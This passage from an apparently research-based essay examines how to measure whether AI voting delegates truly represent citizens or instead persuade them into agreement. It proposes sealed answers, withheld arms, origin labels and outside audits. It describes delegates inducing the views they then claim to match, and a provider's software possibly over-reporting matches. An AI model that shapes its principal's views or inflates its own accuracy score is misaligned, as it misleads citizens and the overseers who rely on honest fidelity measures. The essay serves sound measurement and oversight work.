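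Asking for a sealed answer can also create the view it is supposed to record. Ana had never thought about AI tutors, and a form with only "yes" and "no" would have made her pick one. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 citizens have a view and their delegates match it 70% of the time, while the other 400 citizens answer at random. The delegates match 420 of the first group and 200 of the second, so f is 0.62, but almost a third of the matches are coincidences. If the form offered "no opinion", the organisers would learn that 400 citizens have no view and that the delegates match 70% of the views that do exist. They could then report separately how many of the 400 later adopt their delegate's position.

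People don't always admit to having no opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* instead made everyone take a side, using a slider that could not rest at the midpoint. Some of the people who switched sides may have had no opinion to begin with.

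A sealed answer also protects only against the delegate's influence on that question. Influence from earlier questions may remain, as the drifting first answers in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment suggest. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar effect in a simulated diagnosis task, where people who had worked with a biased AI went on to make its errors when they worked alone. The best time to collect sealed answers is therefore before a citizen has a delegate. Those answers won't cover new questions or later changes of mind, so a platform would also need some citizens who don't yet have delegates in every round of testing.

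### A withheld arm

A withheld arm is a randomly chosen group of citizens who do not see the delegate's position until they have answered. The delegates vote for everyone, so the two groups differ only in exposure. Suppose each arm has 1,000 citizens, and 70.3% agree with their delegate in the shown arm and 62.0% in the withheld arm. The difference is 0.083, and its standard error is:

√(0.703 × 0.297/1,000 + 0.620 × 0.380/1,000) ≈ 0.021

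The 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't require an earlier answer from anyone, and ordinary inconsistency affects both arms alike.

The 0.083 is a net figure, equal to about 12% of the agreement in the shown arm (0.083/0.703). At the rates behind the example, converts make up about 16% of those who agree (0.114/0.703), but 3.1% of all citizens moved the other way and offset some of the conversions. The share of converts can't be calculated from the two agreement rates alone. Those rates would be the same if 8.3% of citizens had converted and nobody had reversed, or if all 38% who would otherwise have disagreed had converted and 29.7% had reversed. From these rates alone, induced agreement could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 54% of the total.

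Sealed answers in both arms would narrow that range, because the organisers could compare how many initial opponents come to agree after exposure and how many do so without it. Broockman and Butler's experiments with legislators' letters had this design. But people who have committed to an answer may be harder to persuade, so the result might not apply to citizens who never gave one. As a remedy, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 that only half of each arm answer beforehand.

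The remedy requires a large sample. Suppose exposure raises agreement by 0.083 among citizens who gave no sealed answer and by 0.050 among those who did. With 1,000 citizens in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference between these effects would be about 0.030, nearly as large as the difference itself (0.033).

Detecting weak influence also requires much larger arms. The table uses an f of 0.62 and includes both ends of the plausible range for a short email.

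| Rates | Difference between arms | Citizens per arm for a 95% interval that just excludes zero | Citizens per arm for an 80% chance of excluding zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.30, d = 0.05 | 0.083 | 250 | 510 |
| c = 0.25, d = 0 | 0.095 | 190 | 380 |
| c = 0.05, d = 0 | 0.019 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The smaller sample sizes are minimums, at which an experiment would miss a real effect about half the time, because the observed difference falls below its true value as often as above it. Habermolt, with 159 delegates, is too small for any row of the table if each user answers one question. It could instead randomise which questions each user sees and pool the results, though several answers from one person would add less information than the same number from different people.

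Two mistakes in the analysis could undo the benefit of randomisation. The first is leaving out citizens in the shown arm who never opened the email, because those who opened it may have differed from the start. The second is comparing the average opinion in each arm. Delegates vote yes for some citizens and no for others, so their influence could cancel out in the average even as citizens come to agree more with their own delegates.

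*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) illustrates the second mistake. It compared three ways of preparing people for group discussion, one of which used an AI to guide their reflection. The overall change in opinion did not differ between the three, which the paper treats as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. But the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group, which can shrink without moving the average, narrowed most after preparation with the AI (by 0.56, against 0.45 and 0.37 for the other two).

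Some platforms will refuse to hide votes from their users and will have to look for accidental variation instead. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used sudden jumps in traffic to a product to estimate how many extra visits its recommendations produced. It concluded that the system caused only about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations, because the other visitors would have reached the product anyway. Counting all clicks would have overstated the system's effect about fourfold, much as counting all matches between a delegate and its user overstates the delegate's accuracy. A delegate platform could similarly use an email outage that kept some users from seeing their delegates' votes, if the outage affected users regardless of their views.

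### Leaks into the withheld arm

Citizens in different arms of a randomized test can still talk to each other. If Ana is in the shown arm and her sister is in the withheld arm, Ana may pass on the delegate's argument when her sister asks about the vote. If such conversations raise agreement in the withheld arm from 0.620 to 0.640, the measured difference falls from 0.083 to 0.063. The smaller difference understates the delegates' influence because some of that influence has reached the withheld arm.

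Organisers can limit spillover by assigning whole households, schools or towns to the same arm. But people in the same group tend to have similar views, so each person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 20 parents per school and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so an arm of 1,000 parents gives about as much information as 510 independently sampled parents.

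Influence can also spread between questions. An explanation that persuades Ana to support disclosure by AI tutors may affect her answer on companion apps, even if she never sees her delegate's vote on that question. Organisers who randomise which of a delegate's votes and explanations each person sees should therefore show or withhold them by whole topic.

Other AI tools are harder to keep out. A citizen in the withheld arm may ask an ordinary chatbot about the rule, and that chatbot may run on the same model as her delegate and favour the same position. If 30% of the withheld arm did this and the chatbot had the same effect as the delegate, agreement in that arm would rise to 0.645 and the measured difference between the arms would shrink to 0.058.

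If these citizens would have asked the chatbot anyway, they would have reached the same view without the delegate, so their agreement is genuine in the causal sense. The withheld arm then correctly measures the delegate's own effect, but not the influence of the model behind both tools. That influence matters more to someone worried about AI companies shaping opinion on AI rules. Asking citizens what else they consulted would show how many used a chatbot. A test that varies the position itself can reveal more.

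### Showing opposite positions

In an opposite-position test, each consenting citizen sees their delegate argue for one side of a question, chosen at random. The organisers count how many citizens agree with the side they saw. If exposure has no effect, the expected share is 50% however popular either side is, because each citizen was equally likely to see the side they already favoured. With c at 0.30 and d at 0.05, the expected share would be 62.5%. An 80% chance of detecting this effect would require about 125 citizens in total, compared with more than 1,000 for a test with a withheld arm at the same rates.

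In the earlier figures for people like Ana, 56.5% would say yes after their delegate voted yes, and 45.5% would say yes after it voted no. So at least 11% would say whatever their delegate said. The true share could be higher, because people who would say the opposite of their delegate offset some of these followers in the difference between the two figures.

Several experiments have used this design with other AI systems. Jakesch and colleagues had their writing assistant argue opposite sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used supporting and opposing comments on each of 120 opinions from a Reddit debating forum, balanced so that half of the comments opposed the participant's first answer.

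That study also found that people moved against the AI's actual stance in 19.3% of cases, but against the stance they thought it had taken in only 12.2%. Some apparent resistance therefore came from misreading the AI's stance, so organisers should ask citizens which side they believe their delegate took.

A test must randomly assign the side the AI argues for, regardless of what the citizen first said. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that when a chatbot pushed people towards stricter judgements, their average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed people towards leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The two groups started so far apart that the direction of the push probably depended on the first rating. People who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more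 moderate one next time, so the ratings would have moved somewhat in the same directions without a chatbot. A control group corrects for this only if it starts from similar ratings.

Real delegates do not choose sides at random, so even a well-run test of how persuasive a delegate can be on either side does not measure how much agreement the delegate's actual votes induced. If one side is much easier to argue, or if most citizens already hold the view their delegate would express, the test result could differ greatly from the effect in ordinary use.

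The test also deliberately exposes some people to arguments against their own view from their own representative. Psychologists usually justify such experiments by debriefing participants, which sometimes works well. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI rebutted each false claim. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the experiment.

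Other shifts have persisted after disclosure. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people made blind choices between faces they liked equally, then rated the chosen faces more highly even though they had by then learned that their choices had been random. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that warning people after they had used a biased writing assistant did not undo its influence.

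The conspiracy debriefing could rebut specific false claims. If Ana reads that parents cannot help with problems they do not know about, there is no false claim to retract, so a debriefing can only present the other side. Leaving her more opposed than before would not be a success either, because a political question has no correct answer for her to return to.

Consent helps, but it changes what the test measures, because citizens who know that their delegate's side was chosen at random will not treat the argument as the delegate's account of their own views. Hiding the random choice would preserve the effect, but the delegate would then be deceiving the person it works for. It is more defensible to tell citizens in advance, use questions on which no real vote is pending, and show everyone the arguments for both sides afterwards. The result will probably understate the influence of an ordinary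 delegate.

### A delayed re-test

Some induced agreement is temporary, and organisers can measure how much by asking citizens again a month later without reminding them of the vote. They also need to ask citizens who were not shown the vote, because people change their answers for other reasons too. Suppose 380 citizens in each group gave sealed answers that disagreed with their delegate's vote. A month later, 91 of those who were shown the vote agree with it, compared with 46 of those who were not. The raw conversion rate is 24% (91/380), but the part due to exposure is 12 percentage points ((91 − 46)/380).

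*Self-delivered misinformation* shows that the correction can be large and is easy to get wrong. In a later memory questionnaire, participants gave a different answer from their original one 70% of the time when they had accepted an altered answer, and 19% of the time when the answer was unaltered. The difference is 51 points, but this probably overstates the effect, as it did in the Lund experiments, because it leaves out the altered answers that people corrected. The result also shows why organisers need a sealed record and cannot simply ask people what they used to think.

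People who return for a second survey may differ from those who drop out. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their comparison of AI with human persuaders 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 participants answered. To compare early and late effects in the same group, the researchers recalculated the immediate effect for only the conversations in the follow-up. In a separate study of charitable giving, they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

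Another method checks whether the people whose views moved most at first are still furthest from where they began. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applied it to 872 participants who had believed the conspiracy and returned a month after a debunking conversation. The paper notes that this persistence measure is not itself a causal effect, because something other than the conversation could explain both the early change and the later belief. It describes this as unlikely because only minutes passed between the first two measurements. On a delegate platform, a week of news and conversations may come between them, which would make the method much less reliable.

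Small samples make fading hard to measure. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a chatbot that favoured moral rules with one that favoured good outcomes. The first chatbot's effect had partly faded by the last measurement (p = 0.017), while the decline in the second chatbot's effect was not significant (p = 0.116). The paper suggests that persistence may depend on the moral principle, but this difference in significance, with about 60 people per group, does not show that the two effects faded at different speeds.

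A delegate's effect would be even harder to track. If 40% of the 0.083 difference remained after a month, the organisers would need about 3,300 returning citizens in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting what remained. They would also have to hide the votes from the withheld arm for the whole month.

Even a precise re-test result is weak evidence of whether agreement was genuine. Ana may keep a view because the delegate gave her a good reason for it, or because she has defended it to her sister. She may also lose a view she held before she had a delegate. The re-test does measure how long the inflation lasts, which helps organisers decide when to hold a fidelity check.

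### A counter-argument and disclosure

In the last test, after Ana says yes, the organisers show her the best case against the rule, preferably written by people who oppose it. They also tell her that her profile contained nothing about AI tutors and that her delegate was guessing. Then they ask again, with "no opinion" as an option. If she still says yes, she has met most of the conditions that deliberative democrats and John Christman set for calling the view her own.

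This tests endorsement and provides very little evidence about cause. Of the 703 citizens who agree after exposure, 589 would have agreed anyway and 114 are converts. Suppose 80% of the first group and 60% of the converts still agree after the counter-argument and the disclosure. These rates are illustrative, but losing a fifth of the first group is not implausible, since a 200-word AI message may convert nearly a quarter of the people who disagree with it.

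| Agreement | Before the test | Still agree | No longer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 589 | 471 | 118 |
| Induced | 114 | 68 | 46 |

The share of agreeing citizens who got the view from their delegate falls only from 16% to 13%. Of the 164 citizens who give up the view, 118 had not got it from their delegate, so an organiser who treated every lost agreement as induced would be wrong about most of them.

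Agreement that persists is not perfect evidence of endorsement either. The people who had chosen faces at random still preferred them after learning the truth, although a random choice gave them no reason to. Ana might also keep her yes because the feeling remains, and supply a reason when asked. Asking her to answer the opposing case in her own words would be more informative than asking only for a second vote.

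The test can itself change citizens' views, so it needs the same precautions as the delegate's email. Some citizens should get only the repeated question, to show how many would have changed their answer anyway. Citizens who disagree with their delegate should also read the best case against their own view. If only those who agree read an opposing case, the test would push opinion away from whatever the delegates had chosen.

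### Questions that invite a yes

Many people agree with whatever a survey puts to them, a habit called acquiescence. This makes "Did your delegate vote as you would?" a poor question, because a yes given out of politeness can look exactly like a yes from someone the delegate persuaded. Suppose 62% of citizens would have voted as their delegate did, and 30% of the others say yes anyway. The apparent agreement is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.734, the same as if the delegates had persuaded 30% of the citizens who disagreed with them, although nobody has changed their mind.

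The simplest solution is to ask for the citizen's own vote without mentioning the delegate. If the organisers want to ask about the delegate, they can give a random half of citizens the reverse question, "Did your delegate vote differently from how you would?" Let m be the true share of matches and a the share of people who say yes when the honest answer is no. If a is the same for both questions, then:

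- Matches implied by the first question: m + (1 − m)a = 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.734
- Matches implied by the reverse question: m(1 − a) = 0.62 × 0.70 = 0.434

The gap between the two is a, here 0.30. Dividing 0.434 by 1 − a recovers the true value of 0.62. Averaging the two would give 0.584, which is too low.

Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had represented them accurately and whether it had said things they would not say. Participants generally gave favourable answers to both questions, so a tendency to answer yes cannot alone explain the high ratings. They may still have been generous to a system they had just used, or have come to share its views.

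Comparing a person's delegate with somebody else's could help detect generosity. Anthis and colleagues did something similar with simulated people, who read one policy negotiated by their own agents and another from a group in which they had no agent. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and in 69% of the others, so most of the apparent success didn't depend on having an agent in the group. Real citizens could rate several unlabelled statements on a question, only one of them from their own delegate.

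Organisers could also insert a wrong vote to see whether citizens object, but the result would depend heavily on how they did it. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that participants corrected 12% of false survey answers in one experiment and 41% in another. One possible reason is that the first experiment altered paper forms with a magic trick, while the second used a computer, where people are quicker to suspect an error. Citizens may object to a delegate's vote even more readily, since they can blame the software.

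### Why one citizen's answer cannot be classified

None of these tests can establish whether Ana's own yes is induced, because she saw the vote and nobody can observe what she would have said that week without seeing it. In the worked example, 16% of the citizens who agree after exposure are converts, so 16% is the best estimate of the chance that any one of them is a convert if the organisers know nothing else about that citizen.

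A sealed "no" would raise the estimate considerably, but only to about a 60% chance that exposure moved the citizen, because about 46 of the 114 who switched to their delegate's side would have switched anyway. A sealed "yes" isn't conclusive either, since a citizen might have drifted to "no" if her delegate had not agreed with her.

Asking Ana does not show whether her agreement is genuine or induced. Low and colleagues suggest having users say whether the agent was wrong or they changed their minds, but her answer would only record what she believes about the cause. Her confidence is no better a guide. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident on average in answers that had been altered without their noticing, but many people are also unsure of unaltered answers.

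An experiment on Ana alone would take too long to be practical. The organisers could randomly show her the delegate's vote on some questions and withhold it on others, then compare how often she agrees. If seeing the vote changed her rate of agreement by 8.3 percentage points, they would need about 250 answers in each arm for even a 50% chance that the 95% interval would exclude zero. At one question a week, that would take nearly ten years, during which her views and the underlying model would both change. With the 15 or so opinions that an average Habermolt delegate has given, the interval would extend almost 50 percentage points either side of the estimate.

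Even the full 500 questions would give only an average for Ana. They might show that her delegate raises her agreement by eight points, but not whether it raised her agreement on the question about AI tutors.

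## How can a delegate system limit this influence, and at what cost?

Ana needs to know about a vote to object to it, and she needs an explanation to judge how her delegate reached it. But hearing about the vote and reading the explanation may also change her mind. A platform that hid every vote would induce no agreement, but its users could not hold their delegates to account.

Explanations do not reliably help people catch a model's mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations tended to make people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking such a question is how a citizen might discover that her delegate was guessing.

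A platform could reduce the conflict by having the delegate explain how it predicted the user's view instead of arguing for that view. Ana's delegate argued for the rule on AI tutors in its email, but to hold it to account, she mainly needs to know why it expected her to support the rule. It could have written that her profile contained nothing about AI tutors and that it had guessed from her remarks about teachers. Nobody appears to have tested whether such an explanation is less persuasive. It would still reveal the vote, and the legislators' shorter letters suggest that some people can be swayed by a stated position with almost no argument.

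A delegate can also limit its influence by sending Ana a short note instead of chatting with her, since conversations were more persuasive than fixed messages in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The drawback is that a note doesn't let her ask questions.

A warning would be easy to add, but the evidence that it would help is mixed. Warnings did not protect users of biased writing assistants, while *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party made it 23% or 28% less persuasive, depending on how strong the message was. Most of the persuasive effect therefore remained, and a delegate's provider would be reluctant to give such a warning.

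### Asking the citizen first

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents for decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote on how to run them. Each agent would learn from its member's messages, opinions and past decisions. If it was unsure how the member would vote on an important issue, it would give them all the relevant context and then ask. AMBCrypto quotes his argument that good decisions often cannot come from averaging people's views "based only on their own information".

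Under this proposal, Ana's delegate would have asked her about AI tutors instead of guessing. But someone has to decide which context is relevant. It could include cases of children who hid their distress, research on whether pupils confide less when adults are listening, or the tutoring company's record on privacy. If the delegate's model selects the context, its prior can influence Ana before there is a vote she could disagree with, and her answer would then look like an instruction. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) cites evidence that language models can change political attitudes even when nobody intends it, so the model could influence her without trying to persuade her.

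One solution is for Ana to give a sealed answer before seeing any context, then read the context and answer again. The first answer can count towards the fidelity score, and the second can decide her vote.

Asking people twice about every vote would remove most of the reason for having a delegate. Measuring fidelity takes far less work, because one sealed answer from each of 1,000 citizens is enough to test a whole system. Buterin's proposal saves effort by consulting people only on important votes where the agent is unsure, so it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. The near-identical opinions on Habermolt suggest that current delegates often fail to do this.

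No published study appears to have measured how many extra questions people would accept from a delegate. The nearest evidence comes from research on AI advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that some alternatives to showing the AI's recommendation and explanation upfront reduce over-reliance, but people rate the experience significantly lower. Low and Duys say that getting Habermolt's users to come back was at least as hard as representing them accurately.

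### Labelling where each view came from

Origin labels record whether each profile entry is something the citizen said unprompted, something she said after exposure, or something the delegate inferred. The platform then leaves entries made after exposure out of fidelity scores and any training. Here is how the labels would apply to four entries in Ana's profile when the consultation on AI companion apps opens.

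| Entry | Label | Use in scores and training | Use in the vote on companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants teachers to keep her informed | Said unprompted | Allowed | Relevant, but about teachers, not apps |
| Distrusts technology companies | Said unprompted | Allowed | Could support either side |
| Supports the rule on AI tutors | Said after exposure | Left out | Too weak to justify a yes |
| Thinks software should tell parents what children confide | Inferred from her support for the rule | Left out | Ignored, since it rests on an answer given after exposure |

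Without labels, the delegate treats the last two entries as strong evidence and votes yes. If the entries are labeled, it has only two usable statements, which do not settle the question, so it should ask Ana or abstain. The inferred entry shows why any view the delegate derives from a labeled one must carry the same label. Otherwise, the delegate could induce a yes from Ana, infer a general principle from it, and treat that principle as her own.

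The labels also change the score. Suppose Ana answered six questions before she saw the delegate's vote and four afterwards. The delegate matches three of the six earlier answers and all four later ones. Without labels, it scores 7/10, or 0.70, just enough to vote without consultation under the threshold used earlier. On the earlier answers alone, it scores 3/6, or 0.50. Six answers are too few to show that the delegate is bad, but the lower score removes the reason for trusting it with more votes.

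This score can still mislead if Ana tends to answer first on subjects she cares about, because her profile probably covers those best. The organisers can avoid this by randomly choosing which questions she answers first.

A platform can apply the "after exposure" label automatically, since it has a log of what it displayed and when. But the log does not record what Ana heard from her sister or another chatbot, or how earlier explanations affected her. The label "unprompted" is also too strong for an interview answer, because the interviewer's questions can steer the reply. The profile should therefore keep the question and Ana's exact words. Low and Duys point to a similar rule in computational grounded theory, a method for analysing text, which requires every claim about participants' beliefs to rest on actual quotes.

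Some labels are meant to make readers wary, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports in its title that one such label failed. An origin label, by contrast, works even if Ana never reads it, because the software excludes the entry from the score. However, nobody appears to have tested origin labels on a delegate.

Their main drawback is that they lose information. If Ana thinks hard about AI tutors after reading the email and becomes a firm supporter of disclosure, a delegate that ignores her new view will represent her worse on companion apps. The platform could show her the opposing case and ask whether she holds the general principle. If she does, the delegate can vote according to it, but her answer still should not count towards the delegate's score, because confirming a view does not change where it came from.

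### Showing both sides

A delegate could also present the arguments for and against a proposal before it votes. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether this balance reduces influence. In the study, 83 people each talked to one of three GPT-3.5 chatbots about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot disagreed with whatever the person said, one agreed, and one gave an argument for and an argument against the person's view.

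The opposing chatbot resembles a delegate that defends a wrong vote. After talking to it, 59% of people had changed their stance, compared with 31% after talking to the balanced chatbot. People also trusted the balanced chatbot more than the opposing one, so a delegate can be balanced without losing its citizen's trust.

With fewer than 30 people per group, the 95% interval for the 28-point difference runs from about 3 to 53 points. The agreeing chatbot's users changed their stance 33% of the time, although it gave them no reason to, so much of the movement with the balanced chatbot may be ordinary inconsistency. The study had no group without a chatbot to confirm this. Becoming unsure also counted as a change, so the percentages don't show how often people switched sides.

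Seeing both sides can make people doubt correct information as well as errors. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested explanations of why a factual claim might be true or false. Seeing both sides made people's judgments more accurate when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Overall, two-sided explanations were not significantly better than showing people retrieved source material. A delegate platform might do as well by linking to the proposed rule and to statements from its supporters and opponents, which would give the model less control over the arguments.

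The corresponding risk for a delegate is that balance raises the reversal rate as well as lowering the conversion rate. Suppose a two-sided email converts 12% of the citizens who disagree with their delegate and reverses 7% of those who agree. A delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.62 would still score 0.62, with no inflation, even though the email had led about nine citizens in a hundred to change sides.

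Someone must also decide whether a summary is balanced. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* lets people on each side of an issue judge. It defines a response as neutral if the response earns the highest approval that both sides share equally, and finds that even people who strongly disagree often agree on what makes a good response. Its balanced responses contain one short paragraph from each side's perspective, which would fit in a delegate's email. But approval does not show that a text leaves opinions unchanged, since most users of the one-sided writing assistants also thought the suggestions were balanced.

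### Abstaining when the citizen has no view

A delegate that abstains gives the citizen no position to adopt. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 citizens have a view, which their delegates match 70% of the time, and the other 400 answer at random. If the delegates abstained for exactly those 400, their blind fidelity would rise from 0.62 to 0.70, and they would cast 600 votes instead of 1,000.

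Real delegates would make mistakes about who has a view. If they abstained for three-quarters of the citizens without a view, but also for a tenth of those with one, they would cast 640 votes and match about 67% of them. Low and Duys think the technical half of the solution is teaching an agent to tell whether it has a real basis for speaking or is guessing, and the other half is making deliberations matter enough that people return to correct the record.

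Abstention also shifts power to citizens with fuller profiles. Delegates for people who had time for a long interview would vote on more issues than delegates for people who answered three quick questions. The language models trained on Brazilian policy choices predicted college-educated people more accurately than others, so delegates that abstained when uncertain could leave less educated citizens with fewer votes. A platform should therefore publish abstention rates by group and ask citizens how they would vote when their delegates abstain, though some will not reply and their votes will be missing.

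### Letting someone else run the checks

A provider that measures its own delegate has reasons to want a high score, and it usually controls the profile, the explanations and the data. An outside body could instead choose the questions, commission the balanced summaries, collect the sealed answers and decide who sees the delegate's vote before answering. Outside checks matter particularly for votes on AI rules, where the company behind the model may have a stake in the result. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether such checks reduce a delegate's influence. The more certain benefit is that the provider could not easily inflate the score.

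Outside checks cost money and put privacy at risk. The outside body would hold a list of how people say they would vote, which a government or an employer might want to see. To avoid this, Ana's own device could compare her sealed answer with the vote and send only "match" or "no match". The outside body would then have to inspect the comparison software, because a provider that wrote it could make it report too many matches. The outside body can also be biased, for instance by choosing easy questions or in its choice of who writes the summaries, so it should publish its methods.

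### What citizens could lose

Strict separation has a serious drawback, because it makes the citizen's uninformed answer the standard. If Ana would have said no only because she had never heard that some children hide their distress, a perfect delegate must also say no. Buterin's objection to averaging views formed without outside information also applies here.

Learning and influence are also hard to separate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI models and conversation styles. Combinations from which people said they had learned more also tended to change their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. These reports don't measure knowledge, because people may think they have learned something when they have only been persuaded. But a platform that removed everything likely to change Ana's mind would probably remove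 much of what she could learn.

Good explanations can also help people reject bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When they saw only the AI's answers, they got 48.5% right. When they also saw explanations written by a language model, they got 72.5% right and avoided 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, up from 27.5%. This conflicts with the finding that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers. The reason may be that people can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's text, whereas Ana has no such text to check when she decides how much a child's privacy matters.

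A platform can preserve this learning by informing citizens through a source other than the delegate under test. Citizens would read a briefing prepared by people on both sides, answer the question, and only then see their delegate's vote. The fidelity score would measure how well the delegate predicted their informed views, and the delegate could not raise it by changing those views. A citizen who wanted her delegate to follow her first instinct could choose that standard instead.

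Good briefings take time to write and to read, so organisers could probably provide them only for a few important votes. On other questions they would have to choose between an uninformed answer, the delegate's guess and an abstention. Low and Duys also worry that people who delegate will lose the habit of arguing things through. Reading a briefing by themselves would do little to restore that habit.
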